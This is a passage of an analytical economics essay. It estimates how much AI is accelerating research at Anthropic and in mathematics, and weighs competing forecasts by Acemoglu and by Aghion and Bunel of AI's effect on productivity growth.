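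In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it contradicts Anthropic by considering it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models and depends on companies for future access. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

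### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It presents this as one of several figures that outside evaluators should eventually check.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the rating. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "led", the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. No task reached full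 autonomy, but AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work.

When a company's model judges its own contribution, the result is weak evidence for the exact figure. Leniency less easily explains the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, provided the judge was equally lenient in February.

The earlier formula for a single wave of automation gives a rough check on METR's figures. If machines fully automated 26% of research tasks and never ran short, and the researchers moved to the remaining tasks, effective research would rise to 1.5 times its old level at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and to 1.8 times at 0.5. METR's figures imply 1.7 times. The agreement is partly luck. The formula overstates the gain because people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, and understates it because it ignores AI's help with the other tasks.

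### Why doubling progress takes much more than twice the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI doubles the pace of AI progress, it must multiply the work of researchers by far more than two. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each source contributes half of the progress and training compute keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total.

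Researchers also need computing to test their ideas. If labour and computing matter equally and the computing for experiments stays on its old trend, output rises with the square root of labour, so a threefold speed-up needs nine times the labour. Cotra estimates that it needs about four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises her estimate of the current figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

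A tenfold gain in what each researcher can do has produced only about twice as much progress. In the Aghion-Howitt model, λ measures innovations per researcher, so this gain does not amount to a tenfold rise in λ.

Cotra's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and computing. At 0.5, as in the earlier example with two equally important tasks, even unlimited labour could only double the rate at which researchers find better methods. If that rate has tripled while computing for experiments grew no faster, bottlenecks in AI research are less restrictive than Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. This is only suggestive, because METR's lower estimates would also fit Jones and Tonetti's assumption.

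Other evidence from inside the company supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, which is a reason to expect newer lines to be worth less. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

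### Mathematics

Outside AI development, the change is largest in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months before December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. The recent rate is more than sixty times the earlier average. The resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved with internal Claude models.

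The research was also cheap. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. It estimates that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Even if every failed attempt cost as much as a success, the total cost per result would be at most about $11,000, perhaps a month's salary for a mathematician.

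This pace cannot last on the same list, because solving 32 problems every six months would exhaust it in about another year. The remaining problems are probably harder on average, as the semi-endogenous version of the model would predict. Part of the jump is also a one-time gain, because mathematicians had built up these questions over decades.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical implications of the OpenAI results, though he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. In the model's terms, λ has risen greatly here, but the new proofs have not yet raised the productivity of the firms that make final goods.

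### Trials and company data

Before AI could do much of the research itself, economists expected it to speed up research mainly by making equipment more important. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson found that progress in computer-vision research depended much more on capital, mostly computers, than progress in other research does.

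This matters because a society can accumulate computers faster than it can train scientists. Suppose research capital grows by 4% a year and the number of researchers by 1%. If capital has a weight of 0.2 in research, total research effort grows by 1.6% a year, and if the weight is 0.6, it grows by 2.8%. Long-run growth in the semi-endogenous version would be 75% higher with the larger weight. In an early draft of their study, they estimated that growth in American productivity could rise to between 1.7 and 2 times its historical average if all research came to resemble computer vision. They assumed that people still did the thinking, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effects of AI that designs and runs its own experiments.

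Randomized trials measure cause and effect better than company data do, but most cover single tasks and older tools. In three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. In a product-development exercise with 776 employees at Procter & Gamble, individuals who used AI did about as well as pairs who did not.

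METR's own trial in 2025 had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI, although they had expected to be faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR 2026). The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks its new estimate of AI's benefit is probably too low. The same problem will affect many such studies.

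Surveys tend to err in the other direction. Because AI makes some tasks quicker, people may take on low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore asks technical workers separately how much faster AI makes them and how much more valuable their work becomes. The second answer is closer to what λ should measure.

In a widely cited study of a company laboratory, Aidan Toner-Rodgers reported very large gains from AI in the discovery of new materials. The study is unusable because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he had been a student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

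Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues measured American firms' investment in AI between 2010 and 2018 by the workers they hired. A typical difference in AI investment between firms went with about 20% more sales over eight years, mostly because of new products. But the firms that invested more did not become more productive, and the largest ones gained most. Firms that already expected to grow may have invested more in AI. The result is also consistent with part of the growth being business stealing.

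### Two estimates from one formula

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu, and *AI and Growth* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, an economist at the Bank of France, use the same formula to forecast AI's effect on the whole economy. The gain in productivity equals the share of costs spent on tasks AI takes over, multiplied by the proportion AI saves on them. If those tasks make up 10% of costs and AI does them 20% more cheaply, productivity rises by 2%.

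Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance. He assumes that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of these within ten years, a share that comes from a study of computer vision. The automated tasks would then make up 4.6% of the economy.

Acemoglu estimates AI's cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments. In a study of 5,179 customer-support agents, also described in Aghion (2025), *Job maker or job taker?*, agents with an AI tool resolved about 14% more issues per hour. In the other, people using AI finished writing tasks about 40% faster. The average is 27%, but labour makes up only a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4%. He calculates that this would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years. Because he expects smaller savings on harder tasks, he lowers the gain to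 0.53%, or about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Aghion and Bunel think these inputs are too low. Computing gets cheaper every year, so firms will find more tasks worth automating, and other studies report wider exposure to AI and larger cost savings. They put a range of published values into the formula and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, with a median of 0.68.

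Smaller differences in three uncertain inputs can produce a tenfold gap in the answer, because the formula multiplies them. The second column of the table shows one set of inputs that would produce the higher figure. These inputs are illustrative, not Aghion and Bunel's own values.

| | Acemoglu | Inputs a little over twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 44% |
| Share of these that firms automate in ten years | 23% | 50% |
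| Saving on the cost of each task | 14.4% | 31% |
| Extra productivity after ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| Extra growth per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Acemoglu's 23% now looks too low because it describes a particular technology at the prices of a few years ago, and the price of AI of a given quality has fallen very quickly since. The size of the saving is more uncertain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* notes that most of the evidence comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that Claude succeeds less often as tasks get longer. Anthropic's economists calculated a gain of 1.8 points a year when they counted only the time AI saves per task, but allowing for failures reduced it to between 1.0 and 1.2. The formula also works best for small changes, since bottleneck tasks limit the gains from large ones.

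Aghion and Bunel compared their estimate with the effects of earlier technologies. If AI raised growth as much as information technology did in the United States, annual growth would rise by 0.8 percentage points. If it matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, the rise would be 1.3 points. Aghion's 2025 article describes these gains as similar to Acemoglu's forecast, but Acemoglu expects output to be only 1.1% to 1.6% higher after a decade. Over the same period, gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year would add up to between 8% and 14%.

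### The addition for new ideas

The task formula treats AI as a cheaper way to make existing products. AI raises the level of productivity once, over the years of adoption, and growth then returns to its old rate. In the Aghion-Howitt model, long-run growth comes from new products, which the formula leaves out.

陈 reports that Aghion, speaking in Shanghai in September 2026, called 0.68 points a lower bound and said that AI's help in producing new ideas could add at least about 0.4 more, for a total of 1.08. Caixin's *2025年诺奖得主阿吉翁：警惕市场竞争不足阻碍AI创新* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues had made these estimates. Neither account gives the calculation behind the 0.4.

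The growth equations imply that if growth starts at 1.5% a year and b = 3, a single 35% rise in λ across the whole economy would add an average of 0.4 percentage points a year over the first decade. In the Schumpeterian version, a 27% rise would have the same effect. AI would also have roughly this effect if it doubled research productivity in about a third of all research and left the rest unchanged.

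That seems possible, given the speed-ups in AI development and mathematics, but nobody has measured a comparable speed-up across a third of research. Ideas also take years to become products. If the average delay were five years, only the second half of the decade would benefit, and λ would have to rise by about twice as much. Aghion's "at least" is therefore too strong for a ten-year forecast, although new ideas could have a much larger effect later.

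### What the productivity figures show

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth averaged about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, and about 2.1% a year since 1947.

The rise from 1.5% to 2.1% is poor evidence for Aghion and Bunel's forecast, although it is close to their 0.68 percentage points. Productivity growth was mostly higher than 2.1% over the previous two years, when firms used AI much less. Output per hour also rises when workers have more equipment, and American companies have been investing heavily in data centres. Aghion and Bunel's figure is meant to exclude the effect of added equipment.

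One year of data could not show whether Aghion and Bunel's forecast or Acemoglu's is more accurate. The two differ by about 0.6 points, while yearly growth in the earlier example with 40 industries has a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Even a ten-year average has a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so it could take most of a decade of data to tell the forecasts apart.

### Why faster research in one industry barely moves the total

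Total growth is the average of all industries' growth, weighted by size. If one of the 40 industries doubled its growth from 1.5% to 3.0%, total growth would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. To add the 0.4 points that Aghion expects from new ideas, that industry would have to grow by about 17.5% a year.

AI could affect growth much more than the size of the AI industry suggests if other industries use it to improve their products. But firms first have to reorganize their work, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the boom in American productivity came only after 1995. While firms are reorganizing, they pay people to retrain and to redesign processes, and statisticians mostly count this spending as a cost, not an investment. Measured productivity can therefore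 look worse while firms prepare for a large gain.

The Aghion-Howitt model also includes a delay, because output drops at first when a higher λ draws workers out of manufacturing. National accounts would show only part of this fall, because they count research spending as investment. Growth figures could therefore look ordinary for several years whether AI has just made research much more productive or has changed very little.
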